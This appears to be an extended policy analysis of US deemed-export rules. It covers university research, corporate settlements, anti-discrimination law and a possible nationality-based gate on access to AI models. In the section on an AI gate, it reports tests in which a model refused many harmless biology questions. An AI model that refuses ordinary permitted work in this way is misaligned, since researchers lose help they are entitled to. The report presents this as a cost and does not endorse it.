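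The exclusion rests on a Cold War directive, NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). President Reagan issued it that September to cover federally funded research at universities and laboratories. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security required the government to control fundamental research, it had to classify the work unless a statute allowed other restrictions.

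The directive is still in force, but Mayer Brown (2026) sees signs that the government may be narrowing the policy for projects or collaborators that pose a higher security risk.

Section 734.8 of the EAR turns the policy into a rule. Research qualifies for the exclusion if scientists in the field ordinarily publish such results and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor can still read a draft for limited purposes, such as checking that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information. But if the researchers give the sponsor a veto over publication, they lose the exclusion.

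A sponsor that adds a clause limiting who may join the research team by citizenship, even as a precaution, can bring results under export control that anyone could otherwise have read. LBNL, a national laboratory in Berkeley, California, tells its researchers that the fundamental research exclusion does not apply if they have accepted such limits.

A university that loses the exclusion does not always need a licence, but it has to classify the results and check each foreign team member's country, as a company would. If a food company could veto publication of a study of cheese, the results would probably be EAR99 and a Chinese student could keep working on it. The same veto over a study of infrared sensors might force her off the project.

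The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology released to researchers for use in their work. The student in the filter example could read her group's unpublished results without a licence but still need one for the manufacturer's manual. If a group decides partway through a project to keep a new method as a trade secret, the method loses the exclusion and becomes subject to the EAR.

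### Refusing the contract, walling off the project or seeking licences

A university that receives a restrictive contract usually tries to negotiate the clause away. If that fails, it can decline the money. If it accepts, it can either use a technology control plan to keep foreign members of the department off the project or apply for a licence for each of them. Declining means the professor loses a grant and the sponsor loses a piece of research. Exclusion mostly hurts the foreign students, who lose a thesis topic or a line on their CV. A licence took BIS an average of 62 days in 2025, so a student waiting for one could miss more than half of a 15-week semester.

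The best figures on how universities choose are old. *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), by COGR and the Association of American Universities, compares two surveys, each covering about six months, of the same 20 research universities. The universities reported every federal award or subcontract they received or were negotiating that contained what the associations called "troublesome clauses".

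| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on publication | 105 | 91 |
| Restrictions on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Clauses that specifically mention export controls | None listed | 26 |
| Other limits on access or sharing | 4 | 37 |
| **All clauses** | **138** | **180** |
| Awards the universities rejected | 15 | 16 |

The whole increase came from newer kinds of restriction, while publication vetoes and nationality clauses became slightly less common. Sponsors may have been writing more of the newer restrictions, but the universities may also have become better at spotting and recording them.

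In the first survey, the universities rejected nine awards over publication terms and four over limits on foreign nationals. They accepted such limits ten times. Settling the terms took an average of 67 days in 2007. The associations reported that such delays could keep students from being hired and hold up dissertations, and that in several cases graduate students could not take part in a project.

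Many of the clauses came from companies. In the first survey, universities reported 47 instances of a standard Defense Department clause requiring approval before anyone released information about a contract. In 31 of those instances, an industrial contractor had copied the clause into its subcontract with the university. The company may have needed it for its own work on a weapon, while the university was doing basic research.

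Restrictions can also be added after work has begun. One university had worked for a full year under terms it had negotiated when the contractor told it that DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, wanted every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. The university and another subcontractor protested.

These surveys show how the rule causes harm better than they show how much harm it causes. COGR and AAU oppose such clauses, and they did not report how many awards arrived without one, so nobody can calculate what share of research was affected. The surveys also miss professors who saw the conditions and never applied. The Defense Department has since told its staff, in 2008 and 2010 memos, to restrict fundamental research only in rare cases, and it amended the standard clause in 2013.

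Stanford's director of export compliance described a less visible cost in Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018). He said that if top universities began to accept controlled work, they could deter the best foreign students from applying. His prediction would be hard to test, because students who choose another university rarely tell Stanford why.

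### The Roth case

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, tried to run a restricted-access project with a mixed-nationality group and went to prison. The Sixth Circuit describes the facts in its ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011).

In 2004 the Air Force hired a Knoxville company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to develop plasma devices that could help control the flight of military drones. Roth was a consultant on the project and owned a minority share of the company. The second-phase contract barred foreign nationals from the work. Roth nevertheless proposed two of his graduate students, Truman Bonds, who was American, and Xin Dai, who was a Chinese citizen.

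The company objected to Dai, so the team split the work by nationality. Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. He also worked with a test device that the government considered a military item in its own right.

When Dai was about to finish his doctorate, Roth wanted to replace him with an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar. The company resisted, so Roth asked the university for support. He told its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that the subject of the research was already public. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. He went in May 2006 and took a printed report, a flash drive and a laptop containing project files. He also had Dai email him another paper through a Chinese professor's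 account.

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011.

Prosecutors brought the case under the Arms Export Control Act and the ITAR, not the EAR's deemed-export rule. The ITAR have a similar rule but leave a university fewer options, because the State Department would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese or Iranian citizen.

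Roth argued that the data was not military because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because the project's final aim was a military drone and the controls covered every stage of the work. A professor therefore can't assume that a project falls outside the controls because its current experiment looks harmless.

Few professors are likely to be convicted as Roth was. The government had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and the trial judge told the jury that a mistake or a good-faith belief was not enough. Roth had signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls and had ignored a direct warning. An honest research group can learn more from the failed attempt to split the work between Bonds and Dai. They had the same supervisor and worked on the same devices, but the plan depended on one of them never seeing the other's reports.

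### GAO's review of nine universities

In 2020 GAO published a review of how universities comply with export controls (GAO-20-394). GAO staff visited nine universities, interviewed about 80 officials and held focus groups with 44 faculty members. They compared each university's policies with eight compliance elements that the State and Commerce Departments recommend, including training, record-keeping and internal audits.

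Seven of the nine universities GAO reviewed generally met the guidelines. The two that spent least on research had more gaps. Four universities did no risk assessments, and three were in the group with the lowest research spending. GAO relied on what officials said about their procedures and did not check whether anyone followed them. It chose the universities partly for variety, so the results don't show how common each weakness is nationally.

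The nine universities had put a lot of work into their precautions. All had an office that reviewed research proposals, and all used software to check names against government lists. Some kept controlled equipment in a locked box inside a locked room, or set up separate computer networks. One searched timecards for foreign staff who had started charging hours to a controlled project.

Officials at four of the nine universities complained that the Defense Department still misunderstood fundamental research, 12 years after its first memo. The department admitted that some of its staff interpreted the rules inconsistently. University officials also found some security briefings of little use. A university association said that in 2015 the FBI asked the association's members to report graduate students who worked in the laboratory late at night and researchers who had attended an international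 conference.

GAO also counted universities' licence applications. From 2014 to 2018, BIS reviewed 680, less than 1% of all the applications it reviewed. It approved 504 (74%), denied eight and returned the rest without a decision. The State Department received 597 and approved about 79%. These figures include shipments abroad as well as deemed exports.

BIS approved only 31 university applications for China in those five years, although about 170,000 Chinese students were taking science, technology, engineering or mathematics degrees in 2018 alone. The exclusion probably explains most of this gap, because the great majority of those students would never have needed a licence. Some universities also avoid controlled work or keep foreign students away from it, and others may have shared controlled technology without realising it. The number of applications doesn't show how much each of these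 explanations contributes.

### What compliance costs

No source here gives the cost of deemed-export compliance alone, but a survey on research disclosure rules, a related burden, gives an idea of the scale. Since 2018, federal agencies have tightened the rules on disclosing researchers' foreign funding, positions and other support. COGR's *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) asked 26 institutions what the disclosure rules would cost them in the first year.

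At the 22 institutions with at least $100 million a year in federal research spending, the expected cost averaged $444,008. That included about $147,000 for computer systems, $140,000 for new staff, $91,000 for existing employees' time and $66,000 for training and other costs. At the four smaller institutions, the expected cost averaged $100,202 and ranged from $60,000 to $150,000.

The institutions volunteered for the survey, so the averages could be too high if those with the highest costs were the most likely to respond. Part of each figure was also a forecast, and four small institutions are too few for a reliable average. COGR's claim that universities would have trouble recovering the money is better supported. The government caps reimbursement for administration at 26% under its standard formula, and many universities would get nothing extra for the new work.

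Northeastern University had only one and a half full-time employees supporting research security compliance, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025).

Waiting for approval can burden universities more than the paperwork does. West (2024) reports survey results on the plans that universities submit to the Defense Department to manage security risks in research. Of 33 respondents, 20 said negotiating a plan usually took five hours or less. But 32 of 36 said the department then took at least four weeks to approve or reject it, and seven said it took more than ten.

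### An illustrative campus budget

The table below is an illustrative calculation for a hypothetical campus with ten controlled projects. The staffing level matches Northeastern's, and every other quantity and price is an assumption. BIS charges no application fee, so the only cost of a licence is staff time.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff | 1.5 full-time employees at $120,000 each, including benefits | $180,000 |
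| Screening | $15,000 for software, plus 3,000 people at ten minutes each and $50 an hour | $40,000 |
| Licences | Six applications at 40 hours each and $75 an hour | $18,000 |
| Technology control plans | Ten plans at 20 hours each and $75 an hour | $15,000 |
| Secured laboratory | $300,000 to convert a room, spread over ten years, plus $40,000 a year for a separate network and door controls | $70,000 |
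| **Total** | | **$323,000** |

That is $32,300 per project. The licences make up less than 6% of the total, so shortening the application form would save very little.

Most of the costs stay the same however much controlled research the campus does. With only two controlled projects and no licences, the university would still pay $293,000, or $146,500 per project. A small university might reasonably refuse all controlled work, or rely on one part-time official and accept the risk. This may partly explain why GAO found more gaps at the universities that spent least.

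The budget leaves out lost research. If six researchers who each cost $70,000 a year lost half of their working time during a 62-day wait for licences, the university would waste about another $36,000. If it turned down one $500,000 award, it would lose more than its whole compliance budget.

### What an AI gate would add

A university can usually confine export-controlled work to a few rooms and projects. AI models are harder to confine, because many universities buy one service for the whole campus. If the government barred some nationalities from a model, the university would have to link user accounts to immigration records and update them as students changed visas or got green cards.

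A ban on a few people can affect many research groups. If one researcher in ten were barred and the barred researchers were spread randomly among groups of eight, about 57% of groups would include at least one. In practice some groups recruit heavily from one country, so fewer groups would be affected, but some would have most of their members barred.

A research group with one member barred from using a model might stop using it altogether. Scientists share code, notebooks and drafts, and an AI system that runs experiments or analyses data may work inside a folder the whole group can open. The professor could let the others use it and have the barred member do the same analysis by hand, but that person would finish later and could not check the others' work. Many professors would probably choose a weaker tool that everyone could use.

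The damage depends on whether the rule restricts accounts or the model's answers. If it restricts only accounts, the barred student can't log in, but her colleagues can show her what the model wrote. This causes little disruption and gives little protection. If it also restricts the answers, her colleagues can't show them to her or discuss them with her, and the group faces the same problem as Bonds and Dai, with new material arriving every few minutes.

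The fundamental research exclusion would help only in part. A group could publish what it discovered with the model's help. But an answer that contained controlled technology would seem more like the filter manual, something released to the researchers so they could do the work, and the exclusion doesn't cover such releases. If an AI company's terms let it veto papers that used its model, that research would probably lose the exclusion. Universities would also have reason to worry about a nationality clause, given how LBNL reads the rule.

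When Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos again after the June 2026 order on the two Claude models, it exempted their foreign employees. A foreign doctoral student on a fellowship may not be an employee, so even at an approved university, her access could have depended on how the university paid her.

Supporters of a gate can reply that it need not cover the whole model. A historian translating letters and an engineer debugging code have no use for detailed help with dangerous viruses, so restricting only that help would affect few researchers. If the gate barred one researcher in a hundred instead of one in ten, only about 8% of the groups of eight would include a barred member. Checks would also cost less. At two hours per person and $75 an hour, a university would spend $750,000 to vet 5,000 researchers but only $15,000 to vet the 100 who work with dangerous pathogens. It should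 already be able to identify most of those 100, because biosafety committees review their experiments.

This reply is convincing if the filters are accurate, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused many of the harmless questions in SecureBio's tests. If the model keeps refusing ordinary biologists, they will apply for the restricted tier to do their normal work, and the university may have to vet 600 people instead of 100. Any foreign biologists excluded from that tier would be left with a model that often refused harmless questions.

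Small universities could have trouble even with a narrow tier. A large medical school can meet OpenAI's conditions for biology research, such as regular access reviews, with people it already employs. A college with one virologist would need the same arrangements for a single user, and she might find it easier to go without the model.

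## What the rule costs firms, and the conflict with discrimination law

Companies can rarely use the fundamental research exclusion, because they keep their best designs and production methods secret. A chip-maker with foreign engineers therefore has to apply the deemed-export rule to much of its ordinary work. It must also follow anti-discrimination laws, which restrict how it asks workers about their citizenship and how it uses the answers.

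### What a company pays for

A company first has to find the right control-list entry for each design and production method, and recheck it whenever the design or the list changes. A mistake can go unnoticed for years. According to an article on JD Supra, staff at Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX, repeatedly gave foreign employees technical data without permission between 2014 and 2023. Collins had misapplied the ITAR's definition of "specially designed", which helps determine whether a part counts as a military item. RTX agreed in 2024 to pay $200 million to settle these and many other violations.

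The company also has to find out which workers are foreign persons and keep controlled files where only authorized staff can open them. Engineers usually prefer a shared server where anyone can find and reuse old drawings. Dividing the server takes extra equipment and administration, and engineers may redo work a colleague has already finished.

The rule also burdens foreign recruits. In FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule*, lawyers at Nixon Peabody advise companies to keep new foreign employees away from controlled technology until the licence arrives. They add that leading technology companies often make continued employment conditional on getting one, so an engineer could move to California, wait several months and then lose the job because BIS refused the licence.

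### Three settlements

After customs officers detained some of its amplifiers, New Focus, an electronics company in San Jose, investigated internally and found that it had also made deemed exports by showing controlled manufacturing technology to two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) announced a $200,000 penalty, which also covered unlicensed shipments to three countries. In its charging letter, the bureau alleged that the deemed exports had gone on for between about 11 months and just over two years.

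Intevac, a manufacturer in Santa Clara, gave a Russian engineer a login that let him view and print drawings for a product used to make hard disk drives. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*, the company applied for a licence on 5 June 2007 but released the technology to him three more times before BIS granted the licence on 20 September. In 2010, an employee of its Chinese subsidiary used a company login to open a controlled file on the California server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) fined Intevac $115,000 for the five violations and treated the releases during the licence review as an aggravating factor.

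BIS apparently did not object to this engineer having the technology, since it granted the licence. Much of the fine was for giving it to him too early. The wait for the licence lasted 107 days. If he cost Intevac $200,000 a year and would have lost half his working time without the drawings, waiting would have cost about $29,000, more than the $23,000 Intevac paid per violation on average. But a violation also brings legal fees, and BIS can stop a company from exporting altogether.

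The most recent of the three cases involved military technology, so the ITAR applied, not the EAR. A subsidiary of Precision Castparts, an aerospace manufacturer in Oregon, made tools and wax patterns for casting turbine blades, some of them for fighter aircraft engines. It employed people from Bhutan, Burundi, El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico and Peru. The Volkov Law Group's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations* reports that all of them were authorized to work in the United States, but the subsidiary had not checked whether they could lawfully receive the technical data.

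The State Department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $3 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024) describes a settlement that lets the company spend $1 million of the penalty on improving its compliance. The company must also appoint a compliance officer and pay for an outside audit. Earlier that year, the department reached a settlement with Boeing that also covered releases to foreign employees and contractors (State Department, 2024).

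| Company | Settlement | What it released | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Focus | 2004, EAR | Technology for amplifiers and telecommunications parts | Two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee | $200,000 for eight violations, three of them deemed exports |
| Intevac | 2014, EAR | Drawings and part numbers for disk-drive manufacturing | A Russian engineer in California; an employee in China | $115,000 for five violations, four of them involving the engineer |
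| Precision Castparts | 2024, ITAR | Data on tools and wax patterns for turbine blades | Employees from six countries | $3 million for 24 violations |

All three companies reported their deemed exports themselves. Self-reporting is expensive because lawyers have to reconstruct who saw which controlled technology, but it also reduces the fine. New Focus paid 38% of the $524,000 maximum given in a case summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

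Suntek Microwave, another Californian company, fared much worse. Prosecutors alleged that it had released controlled technology to three Chinese visitors so that they could take it to China. Suntek pleaded guilty in 2004, in what the Bureau of Industry and Security called the first criminal conviction in a deemed-export case. It was banned from exporting for 20 years and fined more than $339,000, and it sold nearly all its assets to pay the fine.

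BIS did not allege that the employees of New Focus or Intevac had passed anything to a foreign government. In the Precision Castparts case, the US government concluded that some of the releases could have harmed national security. These settlements show how companies break the rule, but they give little idea of how often a breach does damage.

Export penalties in general rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. The 2025 total includes $95 million from Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design tools to organizations on the Entity List, so fines for deemed exports may not have grown at the same rate. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that the government has cut back on training and outreach while fines have risen. This probably hurts small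 companies without export lawyers most.

### Checking citizenship without discriminating

Section 1324b of the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to reject or dismiss protected workers because of their citizenship or immigration status. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green-card holders. Under the EAR and the ITAR, all these people can see controlled information without a licence. The EAR use section 1324b to define a protected person.

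The two laws therefore conflict less than many employers think. A company that cites export control when it turns away a refugee has usually misunderstood the export rules. *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls* (JD Supra) describes a $44,626 penalty against Honda Aircraft for limiting jobs to citizens and green-card holders on this mistaken basis. The Justice Department also settled with American CyberSystems, a staffing company, over a job advertisement with the same restriction.

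Checking a worker's status lawfully is harder. Every US employer must complete Form I-9 to confirm that a new employee is allowed to work, and the employee chooses which documents to show from an official list. A driver's licence and an unrestricted Social Security card are enough for the form, but they don't show whether someone is a foreign person under export law. An employer that demands a passport or green card for the form instead may violate section 1324b.

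In April 2023 the Justice Department published guidance on complying with both export controls and discrimination law. The current version, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), advises employers to check only workers whose jobs involve controlled items, explain why they are asking, and keep the check and its documents separate from Form I-9. The EAR and ITAR restrict what an employer may show a worker, but the department points out that neither contains any hiring requirements.

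General Motors had combined the two checks. The Justice Department found that from July 2019 to May 2021 this led the company to demand unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens. Although green-card holders needed no export licence, GM also required them to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work until at least September 2021. A green-card holder whose passport had expired could have lost a job over a document that was irrelevant to both checks. GM agreed to pay $365,000, separate the two procedures and retrain its staff.

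The Justice Department's largest test of its position was its August 2023 suit against SpaceX. The department alleged that between 2018 and 2022 SpaceX had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to consider those who did. SpaceX had publicly claimed that export law barred it from hiring anyone except citizens and green-card holders. The jobs at issue included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. Many of the people affected might therefore never have needed access to controlled technical information.

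No judge ever decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. The company sued in a Texas federal court, which halted the case that November, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025), SpaceX won by arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, an argument unrelated to export control. The department dropped the case permanently in February 2025, under the Trump administration, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025).

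The guidance remained in use after the lawsuit ended. In January 2026 the Justice Department (2026) closed a complaint against a staffing company that had promised to train its staff with it. An employer can break section 1324b by favouring either Americans or foreign workers on visas, but the department now puts much of its effort into employers that favour the visa workers. It obtained $313,420 from a company whose advertisements had excluded citizens and green-card holders, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with Company that Discouraged U.S. Workers*.

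Workers on temporary visas, such as Chen, the Chinese chip designer in the earlier example, have less protection because Section 1324b's ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects them from discrimination by national origin, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that discrimination by citizenship is not in itself discrimination by national origin. A company that preferred an Indian citizen to Chen because only Chen needed a licence would have a reasonable defence under Title VII. Its defence would be weaker if it rejected a Canadian because she was born in Shanghai. A defence company could therefore struggle to comply with both Title VII and the ITAR, because the State Department considers birthplace when it applies the ITAR.

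### Refusing a customer

Section 1324b protects only workers, so other laws determine whether an AI company may refuse customers by nationality. The main federal law is section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, which dates from just after the Civil War. It gives everyone within the jurisdiction of the United States the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The Supreme Court has applied it to private businesses, and ruled in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) that it forbids discrimination by ancestry or ethnic characteristics. A company that blocked accounts with Chinese-sounding surnames would very probably break it.

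Courts disagree about whether a private business may refuse someone for being a foreign citizen. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, decided in the 1980s, the federal appeals court that covers Texas let a bank deny a credit card to an Indian citizen who lived permanently in the United States. Congress amended section 1981 in 1991, and the appeals court for New York relied partly on that amendment when it reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998).

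The leading AI laboratories are mostly in California, where the law is less favourable to citizenship checks. The appeals court there ruled in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024) that section 1981 protects US citizens from being passed over for jobs in favour of visa holders. It had already held that the section protects non-citizens. A Canadian living in San Francisco would therefore have a plausible claim against a company that refused her an account because of her citizenship.

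She would have a stronger claim under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to all kinds of business and expressly forbids discrimination by citizenship, immigration status, ancestry and national origin. A customer who wins can recover at least $4,000 without proving financial loss. If a model provider unlawfully turned away 5,000 Californians, it could owe them $20 million. They might not have to apply first, because the state's supreme court ruled in *White v. Square* (2019) that someone can sue after visiting a website with the intent to use its service and finding that its terms exclude them. New York's human rights law also covers citizenship and immigration status.

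The Unruh Act permits discrimination by immigration status when federal law requires it, and federal law overrides state law in any case. If BIS orders a company to keep foreign persons off a model, the company has a good defence. The defence would not cover excluding green-card holders, who are not foreign persons under the EAR, or adopting a citizenship rule voluntarily, even if the company sincerely believed the rule made its model safer.

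A company takes less legal risk if it blocks a whole country than if it checks the citizenship of users in the United States, because these discrimination laws mainly protect people inside the United States or the state concerned. Judging customers by their employer, purpose or conduct is also less risky. A court could still find discrimination if the company used one of these as a pretext, for example by demanding proof of employment only from people with Iranian names. No court appears to have applied section 1981 or the Unruh Act to a citizenship check for an AI model, so a developer planning one would have to rely on cases about banks, employers and payment services.

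### Foreign researchers in AI laboratories

AI laboratories depend on foreign talent more than most companies do. Just Security cites a CSET estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of the China-educated researchers, 72% worked at American institutions.

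These figures do not show how many people would need a licence. A researcher who was born in Beijing and became an American citizen counts towards the 70%, as does an American who studied at Oxford, and neither is a foreign person. The laboratories do not publish how many of their staff are on temporary visas, which is the relevant number here.

Safety testing creates the clearest risk of an accidental deemed export. If an Indian tester on a work visa asks a new model how to produce a listed toxin and the answer includes controlled technology, the laboratory may have made an unlicensed export to India. Just Security notes that models in development may be more capable than the public versions and lack their safeguards, so they are more likely to give such an answer.

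Intevac could have prevented its violations by moving some drawings to another server. An AI laboratory can't move an answer that its model hasn't written yet, so it has to rely more on the logs that Just Security recommends. A laboratory that found a breach in its logs could report it and get a smaller fine, as New Focus did. The logs might also deter employees from asking for things they don't need.

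Just Security combines logging with the graded vetting described earlier, in which weapons testers face questions about their foreign contacts but most employees do not. For the few employees who can copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards, it suggests adapting the government's security clearance guidelines on foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. These employees would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the checks would continue for as long as they had access.

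Grading by role should also help with discrimination law, if the laboratory asks everyone in a role the same questions. A rule that every weapons tester must disclose foreign contacts applies equally to citizens born in Ohio and in Shanghai. It will still affect immigrants more, because they are more likely to have family and property abroad. The Justice Department's advice to check only workers whose jobs involve controlled items is harder to follow. If almost any engineer could get controlled information from an unreleased model, the laboratory might have grounds to check all its engineers, but it could not easily say which controlled item each job involved.

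State privacy law hinders the deeper checks. A Californian employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a job candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the laboratory only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists staff vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer AI companies. Withholding the material would keep a spy from learning what investigators know, but it would also deny an honest researcher the chance to correct a mistake, such as confusion with someone of the same name.

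Supporters of graded vetting argue that it confines most of the burden to a few jobs. Suppose a laboratory employs 600 foreign researchers who would all need licences to use its newest model. If each waited 62 days, BIS's 2025 average, they would lose a combined 102 years or so of access. If only the 30 who test for weapons knowledge needed licences, the loss would be about five years. Chinese citizens might have to stay out of some of those tests, but they could keep working on everything else.

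The main objection is that even limited restrictions will drive researchers abroad. China recruits AI scientists through state programmes such as Qiming, and a researcher with offers from several countries may not want to work where the government could suspend her access overnight. The June 2026 order suspended access for Anthropic's foreign staff in the same way for two weeks. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

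Just Security objects that broad bans would drive researchers away, but this objection is much weaker against a contacts review for 30 people. Nobody has measured how many researchers would leave because of either policy. The talent figures show only where researchers studied and work, and many of them chose the United States when it already had deemed-export licensing.

The number of sensitive jobs may grow, though. Laboratories increasingly use their own unreleased models to write code and run experiments, so more of their staff now work with those models every day. If half of the 600 researchers had to question an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, and each needed a licence, the laboratory would lose about 51 years of access instead of five.

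## Whether nationality and affiliation pick out the dangerous user

The burden that the deemed-export rule places on universities and firms would be easier to justify if someone knew how much harm the rule prevents. Auditors and advisers have reviewed it several times since 2002 and learned a good deal about how the government runs it, but not how well it works.

### The official reviews

In 2002 GAO examined whether employers applied for licences when they needed them and obeyed the licence conditions. It analysed a year of licensing records and interviewed enforcement agents, 11 companies that had licences, and 15 that employed foreign nationals but had none.

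The Commerce Department approved 822 applications that year and rejected three, so security depended heavily on the conditions it attached to licences. Defense Department officials said they would have opposed many of the licences without those conditions. But Commerce rarely visited companies to check that they were complying. Its officials told GAO that the system relied on companies being honest, and that enforcement staff couldn't tell, for example, whether a chip's features were smaller than a licence allowed.

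Commerce also looked for employers who had never applied for a licence. It screened about 54,000 visa applications from overseas and sent 160 leads to its field offices, but it couldn't give GAO a full account of what happened to them, so nobody could tell whether the screening worked. It didn't screen people already in the country who switched to an H-1B visa for skilled workers. At least 15,000 people from "countries of concern" did so that year to take jobs in science and technology. GAO recommended that Commerce use the immigration data on these visa changes, as well as monitor licence conditions.

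When GAO reviewed the subject again in 2011, some of the problems had got worse. Commerce had screened only 150 overseas visa applications in fiscal year 2009, because it now waited for tips and intelligence. In 2006 it had started a programme to monitor licence conditions, but it dropped the programme after 2007. Its staff also had trouble deciding who needed a licence. On their advice, the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, applied for 37 licences for foreign scientists in its high-security laboratories. After 17 months, a Commerce official told the agency it did not need to apply for any more.

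GAO also reported that between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Commerce licensed the release of technology to about 3,200 people from the same countries, or about one person for every 330 visas.

This gap doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because many visa holders never see controlled technology and a licence exception covers some nationalities. Commerce argued that the proportion was about right, since only 0.3% of ordinary exports need a licence. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two figures should match.

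A sample could have settled the question. GAO recommended that Commerce check how many visa holders should have had licences. Commerce agreed but never did so, according to GAO's record of the recommendation, which is marked "not implemented". Commerce improved its outreach, set up monitoring of licence conditions and screened more immigration data, but without the assessment it may have been checking the wrong employers.

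The Deemed Export Advisory Committee went further in 2007 and recommended replacing the licensing process. After hearing 45 presentations, receiving classified briefings, and touring companies and laboratories, it concluded that even a perfect American system would not keep most scientific knowledge from enemies, because they could get it from other countries. Three companies had submitted more than half of recent applications, which suggested that many other employers didn't know about the rule or had found ways to avoid it.

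The committee wanted strict controls on a few technologies instead of weak controls on many. It proposed seven steps for each case:

1. Refuse if the person's loyalties probably lie with a country of concern.
2. Refuse if the information is classified.
3. Refuse if its military use is truly significant.
4. Require no licence if the knowledge is readily available abroad.
5. Require no licence for fundamental research.
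6. Let an approved "Trusted Entity", such as a company with a good compliance record, make its own decision.
7. Weigh any remaining cases individually.

The loyalty assessment would cover a person's country of birth, past homes, citizenship and activities. The committee contrasted someone who grew up in Iran and had recently become British with someone who had moved from Iran to Britain as a baby, both of whom count as British under the rule. The assessment would be a better test than the latest passport, but officials would have to judge loyalty, usually from a file and within 30 days. If they missed the deadline without declaring an extension, the person would pass.

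Few of these ideas became policy. In February 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was considering the report as a basis for reform (*U.S. Commerce Department Announces Steps to Implement Deemed Export Advisory Committee Recommendations*, 2008). Twelve business groups, including the trade association NFTC, soon questioned whether the proposals were practical (NFTC, 2008). That May, the bureau asked for comments on narrowing the list of technologies and widening the test of affiliation (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). It hasn't changed its citizenship test, and it doesn't appear to have created Trusted Entities for deemed exports.

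Commerce set up a new committee to work out which technologies deserved control. By December 2009 the committee had a draft method and wanted the bureau to test it, but several members said they couldn't support the method if it covered too many technologies (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2009). The committee never publicly described a method, according to *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (Evans, 2019), and another committee later replaced it.

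### What nobody has measured

None of these reviews estimated how many harmful transfers the rule had prevented. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee counted between one and nine refusals a year over five years, but that number is a poor substitute because an employer may also keep a document from a foreign engineer without applying for a licence. Those decisions don't appear in the licensing records, though some may have stopped a leak and others kept useful information from an honest engineer.

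Successful leaks are just as hard to count. The committee quoted US counterintelligence officials who believed that a significant amount of protected technology left the country this way each year. They called such transfers "virtually impossible to detect" and knew of only one case that had gone to trial. A 2006 GAO review cites an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost". These assessments are a reason to worry about leaks, but they don't show that licensing reduces them.

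An AI provider could measure its own gate better. It could use its logs to compare how often approved and unapproved users try to misuse the model, or hire testers to apply with false identities and count how many get through.

### States that gather technology

A government that wants American technology can ask its citizens abroad to collect it, reward them when they come home, and pressure their families if they refuse. Nationality is therefore some evidence of who poses this threat. According to counterintelligence figures cited by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, people from 108 countries tried to collect sensitive American technology in fiscal year 2005, but a few countries, including China and Russia, accounted for much of the activity.

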